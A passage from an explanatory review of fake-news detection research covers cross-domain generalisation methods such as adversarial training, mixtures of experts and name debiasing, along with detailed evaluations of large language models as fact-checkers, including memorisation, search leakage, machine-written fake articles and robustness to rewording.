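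The difference of 0.26 is a rough guide to how much such a detector would lose on a platform that does not reveal who forwards what. The actual loss could be larger, because a detector that has learned to rely on forwards may, when they are missing, use the text less well than one trained on text alone. The 0.95 might also not hold elsewhere on Telegram, since the detector may have learned which particular channels spread false claims.

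The same project offers some evidence that matching claims by meaning works better across languages than judging whether they are true. Its embeddings correctly matched several German claims with messages in English and Russian, but had trouble with statistical claims about COVID-19 and with telling apart the parties to the war in Gaza, where a small difference in wording can make a claim true or false.

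The most successful transfer between platforms in recent work comes from *E-CaTCH* (2025), a detector that groups posts by event and combines their text, pictures and timing. The paper reports the following accuracies without any further training on the new dataset:

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit | India | 88.2% |
| Fakeddit | COVID-19 | 87.8% |
| India | Fakeddit | 89.5% |
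| COVID-19 | Fakeddit | 89.1% |

The paper credits the detector's design, in particular its use of events and changes over time. If the results hold up, they contradict much of the evidence from other studies. But the share of fake posts differs between datasets, so the accuracies mean little without each test set's majority-class baseline.

The detector's 89.1% accuracy on Fakeddit is particularly surprising, because Fakeddit's labels depend on the forum where a post appeared, and a detector trained on posts about COVID-19 would have had little opportunity to learn this rule. Testing the detector on balanced samples, and with only the text or only the picture, would show whether it has found a sign of falsehood common to all three datasets.

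## Can detectors be trained to work better on unfamiliar news?

Special training methods raise scores on unfamiliar news, usually by one to seven points, but this recovers only a small part of what detectors lose on such news. Researchers group the methods by what they assume about the target domain, the news the detector will be used on. Domain adaptation assumes that some target data is available for training, while domain generalisation assumes that none is, so the detector has to learn patterns from other domains that also hold in the new one.

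Researchers adapting a detector to a new domain sometimes have labelled items from that domain and sometimes only unlabelled ones, which show what the news looks like but not which of it is fake. *Domain Adaptive Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds a portion of the target domain's data to the training set of its system, REAL-FND. *Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection via Variational Domain-Invariant Learning with Test-Time Training* (2025) adjusts the detector on the unlabelled items it is about to classify. When the test items came from a news outlet missing from the training data, its F1 was about one point higher than the best competing method's.

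### Removing clues to the event

A detector trained on posts about a hurricane may learn the hurricane's name, which is useless for the next event. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *EANN*, introduced adversarial training to fake news detection to prevent this. Their system has three parts. A feature extractor turns a post's text and picture into a list of numbers. A detector uses the list to predict whether the post is fake, and an event discriminator uses the same list to predict which event the post is about. If the discriminator succeeds, the list still contains clues to the event. The training therefore uses a loss with two parts:

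L = L_d − λ × L_e

L_d is the detector's loss, L_e is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the weight of L_e. Wang and colleagues set λ to 1. The algorithm adjusts the extractor to reduce L, which favors a low L_d and a high L_e. At the same time, it adjusts the discriminator to reduce L_e, so the discriminator keeps learning to use any remaining clues to the event.

For each weight, the algorithm calculates a gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and then moves the weight in the opposite direction. For the extractor's weights, it reverses the sign of the discriminator's gradient:

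new weight = old weight − η × (gradient of L_d − λ × gradient of L_e)

Here η is the step size. Suppose increasing a weight makes the extractor respond more strongly to the hurricane's name. This lowers the losses of both the detector and the discriminator, with gradients of −0.2 and −0.5. Ordinary training would use only the −0.2 and increase the weight. Reversal flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient, so the sum is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 and the weight shrinks. A weight for a phrase that appears in many events, such as "share before they delete this", might have gradients of −0.2 and −0.05. The sum is then −0.2 + 0.05 = −0.15, so this weight grows.

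Wang and colleagues tested the system on events that were not in the training data. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8% to 71.5% on Twitter posts and from 79.5% to 82.7% on Weibo posts. The Weibo test set had about 1,900 posts, which gives a standard error of roughly one percentage point, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the Weibo gain. But the paper reports only one figure for each version, so it is unclear how much results vary between training runs. The Twitter data was also poorly suited to learning what events have in common, because one event accounted for more than 70% of the tweets.

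The discriminator removes only the kind of clue it is trained to find. In the Weibo data, for example, the house style of the Xinhua news agency marks posts as real whatever the event. Because this style does not reveal which event a post is about, the discriminator doesn't remove it. Testing on new events doesn't expose this shortcut either.

*MOMENTA* (2026) still uses adversarial training, in the form of gradient reversal. It combines this with class prototypes, which are lists of numbers representing a typical fake item and a typical real item. Training keeps these prototypes consistent across domains.

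### Shared parts and specialised experts

Removing the differences between domains can also remove useful warning signs, such as those that apply only to health news. *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* (2021) therefore describes a system, EDDFN, that represents each article in two parts, one shared by all domains and one specific to the article's own domain. Its F1 was up to 7.55% higher than the best earlier method's.

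Nan, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *MDFEND*, developed the idea further with a mixture of experts. Each expert is a small convolutional network that turns the article into its own list of numbers, r. A component called the domain gate receives the article and a vector that stands for its domain, and gives each expert a weight, a. The weights add up to 1, and the detector classifies the weighted sum:

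v = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₜrₜ

With three experts, the gate might use weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for a health story and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for a financial one. All experts learn from all the data, but each can specialise.

Nan and colleagues also compiled Weibo21, a set of 9,128 Chinese posts that ten people sorted into nine topics. MDFEND's F1 averaged 0.914 over ten runs, compared with 0.898 for a text-only version of EANN and 0.880 for BERT trained on all the topics together. BERT was at a disadvantage because Nan and colleagues kept its pre-trained weights fixed. Training on all the topics did not always help. A convolutional network's F1 on health posts was 0.905 when it was trained only on health posts and 0.877 when it was trained on all nine topics.

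Every topic in the test set was also in the training set, so these scores don't measure performance on unfamiliar news. The gate needs a vector for each domain, and a new domain has none. When two of MDFEND's designers and four other researchers later trained it on Weibo news from 2010 to 2017 and tested it on news from 2018, its macro F1 was 0.705, below BERT's 0.760 and a simple recurrent network's 0.717. The test treated each publication year as a domain, so the gate could not have learned a vector for 2018 from the training data, which may explain the poor result.

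### Names whose associations change

That test comes from *Generalizing to the Future* (Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to make detectors rely less on names. In its Weibo data, 3% of the 29 items that mentioned Donald Trump between 2010 and 2017 were fake, compared with 67% of the 144 from 2018. For the footballer Lionel Messi, the share rose from 0% of 8 items to 89% of 95. A detector trained on the earlier years would learn to associate both names with real news.

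Their method, ENDEF, trains two networks side by side. One receives the whole text and the other only the names of people, places and organisations in it. During training, the prediction combines their scores:

probability of fake = σ(0.8 × text score + 0.2 × name score)

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability in logistic regression. The name network already accounts for the names, so the text network gains less from learning them and more from learning other patterns. After training, Zhu and colleagues discard the name network and use the text score alone. Suppose a fake story from 2018 about Trump has a text score of 1 and a name score of −3. The combined score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2, which gives a 0.55 probability that the story is fake. The text score alone gives 0.73. The names still have some influence, because the text network also receives them.

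Zhu and colleagues added ENDEF to five detectors and averaged ten runs of each. Macro F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on the 2018 Weibo news and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, and nine of the ten gains were statistically significant. Part of the gain may arise because the method also randomly deletes or hides some words and names during training. The choice of base model mattered more, as BERT without ENDEF beat the recurrent network by 4.3 points on Weibo.

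They also tested the method on ten months of items from a working Chinese detection system, 30,977 real and 774 fake. Adding ENDEF improved the detectors' macro F1 by 0.6% to 2.6%. Company rules kept them from publishing the actual scores, so readers can't tell whether the improved detectors were good.

Another way to prepare for later news is to forecast its topics. Researchers sort past news into topics, extrapolate how common each will be in the next few months, and weight the training items to match. If health stories make up 10% of the training data and the forecast is 20%, each health story counts twice. This can help with regular patterns, such as exam rumours every summer, but no forecast based on the news of 2019 would have included COVID-19. The weighting also leaves the labels unchanged, so if Trump stories have changed from mostly real to mostly fake, giving the older ones more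 weight makes the detector worse.

### Updating with a few new labels

Few-shot updating uses a small number of labelled items from the new event instead of relying on forecasts. *Multi-modal Misinformation Detection* (2022), a survey, describes a system that uses these items to compute parameters for the event, then uses the parameters to classify the event's other posts. Meta-learning can prepare a detector for such updates during training. The algorithm treats one training event as new, updates the detector on a few of its posts, measures the errors on the rest, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next update works better.

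*Adaptation Method for Misinformation Identification* (2025) compares methods that use only unlabelled items from the unfamiliar news with methods that choose a few of those items for people to label. Almost all of the methods that used labels did better. Without labels, the paper's own system averaged 76.0% accuracy on four PHEME events, but its F1 was 80.9% on real posts and 54.5% on fake ones.

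Few-shot updating is hard to do quickly in practice because it needs labeled examples, and fact-checkers need hours or days to settle the first claims about a new event.

### Modelling users with a language model

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, propose a system called DAUD for domains with no labelled data. It is based on the assumption that people who share news keep some of their habits when the subject changes. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first summarises each article's tone, structure, consistency and sources. It then writes a profile of each user, predicts from the profile which past stories the user reposted, and revises the profile until the predictions match the record. Finally, it generates extra reposts and comments that the user might have made. Another network learns to keep only the features that are useful across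 domains.

Yang and colleagues trained the system on two of three domains (politics, entertainment and COVID-19), tested it on the third, and averaged the results of five runs. For comparison, they also trained it on all three.

| Test domain | Best earlier method, F1 | DAUD, F1 | DAUD with training data from the test domain, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 75.9% | 78.0% | 96.5% |
| Entertainment | 71.7% | 73.3% | 89.1% |
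| COVID-19 | 70.6% | 73.0% | 92.3% |

The system scored 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than the best earlier method, but 16 to 19 points lower than it did when it had data from the test domain. It therefore closed about a tenth of the gap.

Yang and colleagues report that the gains are statistically significant at the 5% level, but don't say how much the five runs differed. Repeated runs reflect only chance in training, because the test articles stay the same. The politics data has 686 articles, so even a test on all of them would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, nearly as large as the 2.0-point gain.

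The system also relies on an article's reposts and comments, which may not exist when a story first appears, and on users who are active in several domains. The researchers leave the problem of working without such users to future work. They divide their data by domain and do not mention dates, so a user's profile could include reposts made after the test article appeared. *Revisiting Fake News Detection* (2024) proposes a stricter procedure that divides articles, users and reposts by date.

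### Writing style, advertisements and share buttons

Hoy's second study kept the algorithms simple and changed the features instead. Hoy repeated the test in which word-based detectors trained on NELA articles correctly labelled 60% to 70% of fact-checked Facebook links. This time Hoy used five sets of style measures from earlier research, each with 21 to 118 features.

Hoy also added four "social-monetisation" features, which count a page's advertisements, links to other sites, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. Hoy reasoned that many fake news sites exist to earn advertising money, so they fill their pages with advertisements and encourage readers to share. A program counted the advertisements by searching each page's code for patterns from a public list that ad blockers use.

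The averages in this table are calculated from Hoy's results for each combination of features and algorithm.

| Features | Combinations | Average accuracy on Facebook links | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts and embeddings | 26 | 64.7% | 70% |
| Style measures | 30 | 65.6% | 73% |
| Style and social-monetisation features | 30 | 68.0% | 75% |

On average, style measures were only about one point better than words, so most of their three-point lead in the last column comes from a few good combinations. The social-monetisation features helped more consistently, improving 28 of the 30 combinations, with an average gain of 2.3 points over all 30. The number of advertisements was the second most important feature on the Facebook links, after exclamation marks.

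Hoy then kept only the 33 features that had been useful on both the NELA articles and a sample of the Facebook links, and accuracy rose to 76%. This figure is slightly too high because Hoy used some of the Facebook links to choose the features. The significance tests are also too optimistic because they assume independent results, but each of the ten test rounds drew 500 real articles from the same 798, so any two rounds shared about 313.

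It is also unclear what the new features detect. The number of advertisements depends much more on the website than on whether a story is true, so a detector that uses it is partly rating publishers. Unlike memorising publishers' names, this may still help on sites the detector has never encountered. But Hoy does not describe removing Facebook links from publishers that were also in the training data, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain would remain on new sites. Publishers could also defeat the feature by changing their page layout.

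### How unfamiliar the test news was

In most of these experiments, the "unfamiliar" news came from the same collection as the training data. The Weibo posts in the EANN test covered new events, but their labels came from the same organisations as the training labels. *Consistent and Invariant Generalization Learning for Short-video Misinformation Detection* (2025) uses two existing video collections, which a language model, with manual checks, sorted by topic into nine domains. Such tests measure how well a detector handles new subjects, but not new labelling rules, which caused some of the largest losses in cross-dataset tests.

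In the study by Yang and colleagues, politics and entertainment are the two halves of FakeNewsNet, and only the COVID-19 data comes from elsewhere. The shared source does not seem to have made the test much easier, since DAUD scored about the same on COVID-19 as on entertainment. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes the newest system of this kind, which selects evidence by date. It was trained on two datasets at a time and tested on the third, and it did best on two of the three. But two of the datasets are again the halves of FakeNewsNet. Hoy's study is the clearest exception, because its training labels came from publishers' reputations and its test labels came from fact-checkers' verdicts.

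### Results from other research teams

The teams that designed the methods reported most of the gains, and later comparisons by other teams have been less favourable. When Yang and colleagues tested EANN on unseen domains, its F1 was between 52% and 58%. In *RAAR*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested five older methods on three collections: news articles (AMTCele), tweets about breaking news (PHEME) and tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories (COCO). In each collection, they trained the methods on some domains and tested them on others they had picked for being difficult.

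| Method | AMTCele, F1 | PHEME, F1 | COCO, F1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDFEND | 0.630 | 0.420 | 0.662 | 0.570 |
| EDDFN | 0.678 | 0.278 | 0.680 | 0.545 |
| MetaAdapt (few-shot updating) | 0.677 | 0.433 | 0.487 | 0.532 |
| CANMD (aligns old and new domains) | 0.342 | 0.481 | 0.579 | 0.468 |
| MOSE (mixture of experts) | 0.330 | 0.534 | 0.348 | 0.404 |

No method did well on all three collections. MOSE's score on AMTCele is what a program would get by putting nearly every article in the same class. The scores are probably lower than they would be on typical news, because Liu and colleagues chose hard domains. They were also promoting a rival system and had little reason to tune the older ones.

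Still, the comparison suggests that a stronger pre-trained model helps more than a special training method. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3, a language model with eight billion weights, on the training domains without any of these techniques, and its average F1 was 0.678. Their own system reached 0.712. It gives a larger version of Qwen3 similar examples from the training domains and trains it to reason about them. Yang and colleagues left other cross-domain systems based on language models out of their comparison, arguing that they do not explicitly transfer knowledge between domains, so it is unknown whether DAUD would beat them.

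## Do large language models detect fake news more reliably?

The newest large language models recognise most wholly invented stories, and with a web search they can check claims that a text-only detector cannot verify. On the standard datasets, though, models trained on labelled news still tend to beat language models given only an instruction. Language models' scores are also harder to trust in one respect, because the published fact-check may be in their training data or turn up in a web search.

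In 2024, the study *Bad Actor, Good Advisor* found that a fine-tuned BERT beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. According to the summary in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (Lu and Setiawan, 2026), the study concluded that language models are weak judges on their own but useful advisers. The models have improved greatly since then, and many now search the web or write out their reasoning before they answer. Most tests published in 2026 cover models from 2025, so the latest models may do better than the scores below suggest.

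### Prompting, fine-tuning and advising

The simplest method is to paste in the article and ask whether it is fake, which takes no labelled training data. The model's answer is one word, but researchers can also get a score from it. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, so the score is

P(true) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.12 and "False" 0.48, the score is 0.2.

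Fine-tuning a language model works as it does for BERT, but the models are so large that researchers often leave the original weights alone and train a small correction. The usual technique is called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It replaces a table of weights W with

W + (α / r) × B × A

where B and A are two narrow tables and r, the rank, is their width. *MANTIS* fine-tunes Llama 3.1 with r = 32 and α = 64. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, B and A together have 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% of the 16.8 million in W.

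Researchers can also keep a small trained classifier and give it the language model's analysis as extra input, as Yang and colleagues do in their system for unseen domains. They warn that the analysis can contain invented details, such as participants who do not appear in the article, so their network also learns to discard unreliable features.

None of these methods gives the model any information about events after its training. For that it needs evidence from outside.

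### Checking one claim with a web search

In November 2025, fact-checkers examined a claim that UK residents over 60 can get a free lifetime exemption from the TV licence, the fee that funds the BBC. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, include it in a test set of 901 claims. Search-based systems differ in their details, but a typical one would check it roughly as follows:

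1. The language model turns the claim into search queries, such as "free TV licence age UK".
2. A program sends the queries to a search engine and keeps the top results. *PASS-FC* (2025) describes a system that keeps ten per query and, in tests, only those published before the claim was checked.
3. The program looks up how reliable each site is. The system in *Towards Robust Fact-Checking* (2025) uses the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check.
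4. It downloads the full pages, because the short extracts on a results page often lack the necessary context.
5. The language model compares the claim with the pages. Since 2020, free licences have gone to households with someone over 75 who receives Pension Credit, a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. The claim gets the age wrong and leaves out the benefit.
6. The model gives its verdict, "refuted", with links to the pages. *PASS-FC* starts a second round of searching if the first verdict is "contradicted" or "inconclusive". This reduces the risk that the verdict depends on one outdated page.

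Large language models can search the web for evidence about a claim, which a text-only detector cannot do, but this method can fail at any step. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, asked 15 models to assign about 6,100 claims to PolitiFact's six grades. Web search raised GPT-4o's macro F1 by 0.50. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search and almost never cited a page. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in only 14 of its answers.

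### Language models against trained classifiers

*Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in several languages. Fine-tuned models, even small ones, usually did better. The prompted models had only seven to twelve billion weights, so the comparison does not cover the largest models.

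*MANTIS* compares fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa with seven prompted models, including larger ones such as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It tests them on the latest 20% of each class in the two halves of FakeNewsNet, PolitiFact and GossipCop. The system that *MANTIS* proposes, a fine-tuned Llama with eight billion weights, had the highest accuracy on PolitiFact. On GossipCop, another specially trained detector was slightly more accurate. Fine-tuning a small language model on suitable data therefore worked better than prompting one almost nine times its size.

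These tests favour the trained models because their training and test articles come from the same collection. In GossipCop, for example, nearly all the real articles came from one entertainment site. Trained models can pick up on this pattern, which a model given only an instruction has no way to learn, so part of their lead may come from such shortcuts. Prompted models are at less of a disadvantage on unfamiliar news, where these shortcuts stop working.

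Using a large language model as an adviser raises accuracy, but the size of the gain depends on which detector it is compared with. In *Lifelong Evolution* (2025), ARG, the adviser system from *Bad Actor, Good Advisor*, reached 84.7% to 87.4% accuracy on four test sets, while RoBERTa alone reached 73.0% to 76.3%. But FTT, a detector that models how news changes over time and uses no large language model, reached 84.5% to 85.9%. ARG's lead over FTT was 0.2 to 1.6 points, about as much as results varied between training runs.

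Larger models do not always help either. *RoE-FND* (2025) found that the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 was only slightly more accurate than the seven-billion-weight version. The tested system guides the model with similar past cases, which may compensate for some of the smaller model's weaknesses.

### Answers from memory

A language model's training text includes news, encyclopedias and, very likely, fact-checks. If the model has learned from this text whether a story was true, it can give the right verdict without evaluating the story, and its score is a poor guide to its accuracy on new stories. The obvious test is to compare its accuracy on claims from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training text ends.

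Studies conflict on whether large language models do worse on claims made after their training cutoff. *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT* (2023) found that an early OpenAI model did worse on PolitiFact claims made after its cutoff. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023) found no sudden drop for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested a set of 61,514 claims and found higher accuracy on those from after the cutoff, with GPT-4o rising from 72.6% to 80.5% and GPT-3.5 from 66.1% to 79.8%.

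In the PolitiFact data of the 2023 study, 72% of the claims made after the cutoff were rated "false" or "pants on fire", a much larger share than before the cutoff, because PolitiFact had started to check more rumours from social media. A model that tends to answer "false" would score higher on these newer claims even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones. Saju and colleagues also note that a new claim can concern an old event, and that companies may update a model after its official cutoff.

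He and colleagues tested for memorised knowledge. They asked each model to write a fact-check of a claim without searching, extracted the evidence from it, and measured how well this matched the evidence in the professional fact-check. If the match exceeded a threshold on three measures, they counted the claim as one the model could probably settle from memory. All 901 claims date from October to December 2025, after the stated cutoffs of GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini 3 models in the test.

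Even so, 17% to 29% of the claims exceeded the threshold, depending on the model. One was the claim about the TV licence, since the licence rules had been public for five years. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. This claim was new, but a model can refute it by combining his birth year, 2006, with the minimum age of 30 for senators. The measure is imperfect, because two of its three thresholds matched human annotators' judgement on only 76% and 82% of a sample.

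He and colleagues then let the models search the web and compared their scores on the two groups of claims. Every model scored higher on claims it could probably settle from memory. The largest gap in macro F1 was 11.3 points, for Gemini 3.0 Flash. The gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were smaller and could be due to chance. On claims they could not settle from memory, the models also needed more searches that explored a new angle, so background knowledge apparently helps a model search as well as judge.

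Only 154 claims were unfamiliar to all six models. On these, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest macro F1, 55.9%, and GPT-5.2 had 51.7%. The highest accuracy was 63.6%, lower than the 68.2% that always answering "refuted" would have achieved, because 105 of the claims were false. Always answering "refuted" would have had a macro F1 of only 27%, though, so the models did get some useful information from their searches. With 154 claims, the standard error of an accuracy is about four points, too large to rank the models.

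### Removing the names

Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with fact-checkers' verdicts and archived web evidence. They replaced people's names, place names and dates with placeholders and asked the model for a verdict without showing it any evidence.

| Qwen3-14B on 2,554 claims | Original claims | Names removed | Always "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
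| Share of true claims it recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Share of false claims it recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% | 100% |

The model correctly identified far fewer true claims, but its accuracy hardly changed because it labelled nearly everything false, which is usually correct in this dataset. For the claim that Russia had developed a COVID-19 vaccine, the model's probability of "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00. The stable accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the model did not rely on the names.

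Part of this drop was unavoidable because replacing names made some claims impossible to check. The program also replaced "COVID-19", which it mistook for a person's name, so a claim that a country had a COVID-19 vaccine no longer identified the country or the disease. To separate the loss of information from the loss of memorised outcomes, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text dates from before nearly all the claims. It recognised more true claims after the names were removed (69%, up from 39%), so they attribute most of Qwen's drop to memorised outcomes. However, GPT-2-XL is a much weaker model and was less accurate than always answering "false", so its results are a poor guide to how Qwen would perform without memorised outcomes.

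Exposure to a dataset does not guarantee high scores on it. *DCR* (2025) found signs that the larger Qwen2.5 models had been exposed to material related to LIAR2, a newer version of LIAR with the same six grades. Yet even the best of the models deliberately trained on the test data reached only about 45% to 50% accuracy.

### Search results that contain the verdict

Web search gives the model a second way to get the answer. If a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a claim that PolitiFact rated false in 2022, the search will probably return PolitiFact's article, and the model only has to copy the verdict.

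DeVerna and colleagues found that GPT-4o with search included a link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to the article whose verdict it was supposed to predict. Finding the published verdict may therefore explain much of the 0.50 gain from search.

Their best result has the same limitation. They built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the summaries that best matched the claim. GPT-4o reached a macro F1 of 0.90, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for models without the summaries. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and for 98% of the claims, the summary of the fact-check on that claim was among the six best matches. The test shows that language models are good at finding an existing fact-check and applying it. This is useful when an old rumour returns, but it is weak evidence of how well the models judge claims that nobody has checked.

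Several research teams now try to keep the verdict out of the search results:

- *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025) excludes well-known US fact-checking sites and results that contain words such as "debunk". This left 667 claims without any evidence.
- *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) blocks more than 150 fact-checking sites and tells the search engine to return only pages from before the claim.
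- *RAEGNet* adds a screening step in which a language model reads each result and removes any that settles the whole claim, such as an official denial.

Date filters do not remove all evidence from after a claim. Lu and Setiawan found that 4.1% of the evidence in the numerical benchmark still dated from after the claim. In AVeriTeC, they could reliably date only about 40% of the evidence, and 18.8% of that was from after the claim.

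They also measured how much the later evidence helps. Qwen3-14B classified 75.3% of AVeriTeC's claims correctly with no evidence, 78.2% with evidence from before the claim, and 84.4% with all the evidence. The last gain, of about six points, overstates the effect of later evidence, because they could find no evidence dated before the claim for more than half of the claims. On claims that did have earlier evidence, adding later evidence raised accuracy by 3.1 points.

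Hindsight matters because the evidence on a claim can change. In 2020, Facebook removed posts saying that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. It allowed them again in May 2021, after scientists and officials had begun to take the possibility more seriously. If a model gives today's answer to a question from 2020, that does not show it could have judged the evidence available then.

### Verdicts on news as it develops

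*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 4,392 claims about 737 news events from November 2025. Each event has three sets of evidence, with cutoffs three days before the event, on the day, and three days after. Claims are labelled real, fake or ambiguous according to what the evidence available at each cutoff supports, and human reviewers checked the labels. At the earliest cutoff, 84% of the claims were ambiguous.

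| Model | Accuracy, evidence from before the event | Macro F1, same evidence | Accuracy, evidence up to three days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 80.7% | 64.2% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.4% | 53.7% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3, 235 billion weights | 66.7% | 54.5% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion weights | 23.7% | 33.5% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 78.7% | 60.3% | 50.1% |
| Always "ambiguous" | 84.2% | 30.5% | 33.9% |

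Llama 3.3 was badly overconfident, giving definite verdicts on claims that nobody could have settled yet. GPT-5.2 recognised most of the open questions, but it would have been more accurate if it had always answered "ambiguous". Xu and colleagues say the small Llama 3.1 was also aware of uncertainty, but it was right only half the time once the evidence was complete, so it may have answered "ambiguous" too often.

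Given evidence from after the event, the best models judged about four in five claims correctly, an encouraging result for news from after their training cutoffs. But the claims were probably easier to judge than real misinformation, because a language model wrote them from the headlines and the evidence, and nobody was trying to make them convincing.

### Machine-written fake news

Language models can also write fake news, and the detectors in earlier sections learned mostly from human writing. Su and colleagues found in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (2023) that many existing detectors tended to flag machine-written articles as fake, true or not, and often classified human-written fake news as real. A detector can learn this bias from a training set in which most of the machine-written articles are fake. The bias becomes a serious problem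 as honest newsrooms use language models to edit or translate their reports.

*Many Ways to Be Fake* tests the latest models on 6,798 machine-written fake articles. Its researchers used six strategies to turn claims from Snopes into articles. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the articles, starting with a short brief and then writing a full article of about 450 to 650 words. A smaller model then revised each article in one of four ways, for example by adding invented experts or true background facts, and a program removed leftover notes and disclaimers. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 480 articles, and after unsuitable ones were removed, about 96% of the sample met the standard.

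The table averages the results over the two ways the researchers organised the revisions. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash used a medium reasoning setting, which makes the model work through the problem before it answers.

| How the article became fake | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented from a topic alone | 11% | 66% | 91% |
| Built around a false claim | 29% | 88% | 95% |
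| Small changes to true facts | 2% | 49% | 63% |
| True claim in a false context | 2% | 45% | 65% |
| Invented background for a claim | 1% | 51% | 74% |
| Imitation of a real article | 13% | 62% | 76% |
| Average | 10% | 60% | 77% |

The newer models detect most stories built around a false claim. One such article reported that the comedy trio the Three Stooges had performed at the first Super Bowl, and cited an invented archive. The models do much worse when most of the article is true. Adding true background facts and a more professional style also made articles harder to detect than adding invented experts did, perhaps because the model can check whether an expert exists.

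Reasoning helped one model only. It raised Gemini-3-Flash's average from 68% to 77%, but GPT-5.1 scored 61% without reasoning and 60% with it.

Every article in this test is fake, so these accuracies are recall, and a program that always answered "fake" would score 100%. GPT-4o scored 10% because it called nearly everything real. The newer models may score higher partly because they answer "fake" more readily, and we can't measure how many false alarms this would cause without real articles in the test.

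Accuracy also varied by topic. Both GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash did best on articles about AI and technology and significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also weak on local and community news, and Gemini-3-Flash on politics and policy. The researchers suggest that the models' training text covers technology more than local affairs and specialised medical questions. That could explain GPT-5.1's weakness on local news, but it explains Gemini-3-Flash's weakness on politics less convincingly, because news sites cover politics heavily.

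### Rewriting an article without changing its claims

A detector that judges truth should give the same verdict when someone rewords an article but keeps its facts. *MANTIS* tests this by rewriting each article to change its writing style, its emotional tone, or how strongly it urges people to share it. The rewrites make fake articles more sober and real ones more sensational. Two annotators checked 60 of the rewritten texts and found that 58 kept the original claims.

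Every existing detector in the comparison lost accuracy on at least one kind of rewriting, and the prompted language models lost more than the fine-tuned ones. A prompted Llama 3.1 changed its prediction for 41 articles only when the style changed, for 42 only when the emotion changed, and for 82 only when the appeal to readers changed. Prompted language models therefore also rely on presentation, even though they were not trained on a dataset where presentation gives away the label.

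Researchers can reduce the problem by training on rewritten articles. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) trains on articles rewritten to change their emotional tone. *MANTIS* generates six versions of each training article and, at every step, trains on the one that the detector currently gets most wrong. It measures the share of articles that a detector classifies correctly in their original form but gets wrong in at least one rewritten form. On GossipCop, this share was 5.1%, compared with 8.6% for the best earlier method. On PolitiFact it was 7.5%, compared with 8.6%, a difference of about one article in a test set of 90.

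### Missing verdicts, languages and politics

Language models often give no verdict at all. Saju and colleagues allowed the models to answer "no verdict", and GPT-4o did so for 43% of the claims. Its 73% accuracy can only refer to the claims it answered, because it answered just 57%. Counting correct verdicts as a share of all claims changes the ranking:

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy on answered claims | Correct verdicts, share of all claims |
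|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 25.6% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o's tendency to leave claims unanswered may be more useful than GPT-3.5's extra correct answers, because a human fact-checker can review the unanswered claims. Readers cannot see this trade-off in a study that reports only accuracy.

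Answers can also depend on settings unrelated to the claim, such as the limit on answer length. Xu and colleagues first limited each answer to 128 tokens. Models that write out long reasoning hit the limit before giving a verdict and scored close to zero. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 72.1%, about the same as GPT-5.1.

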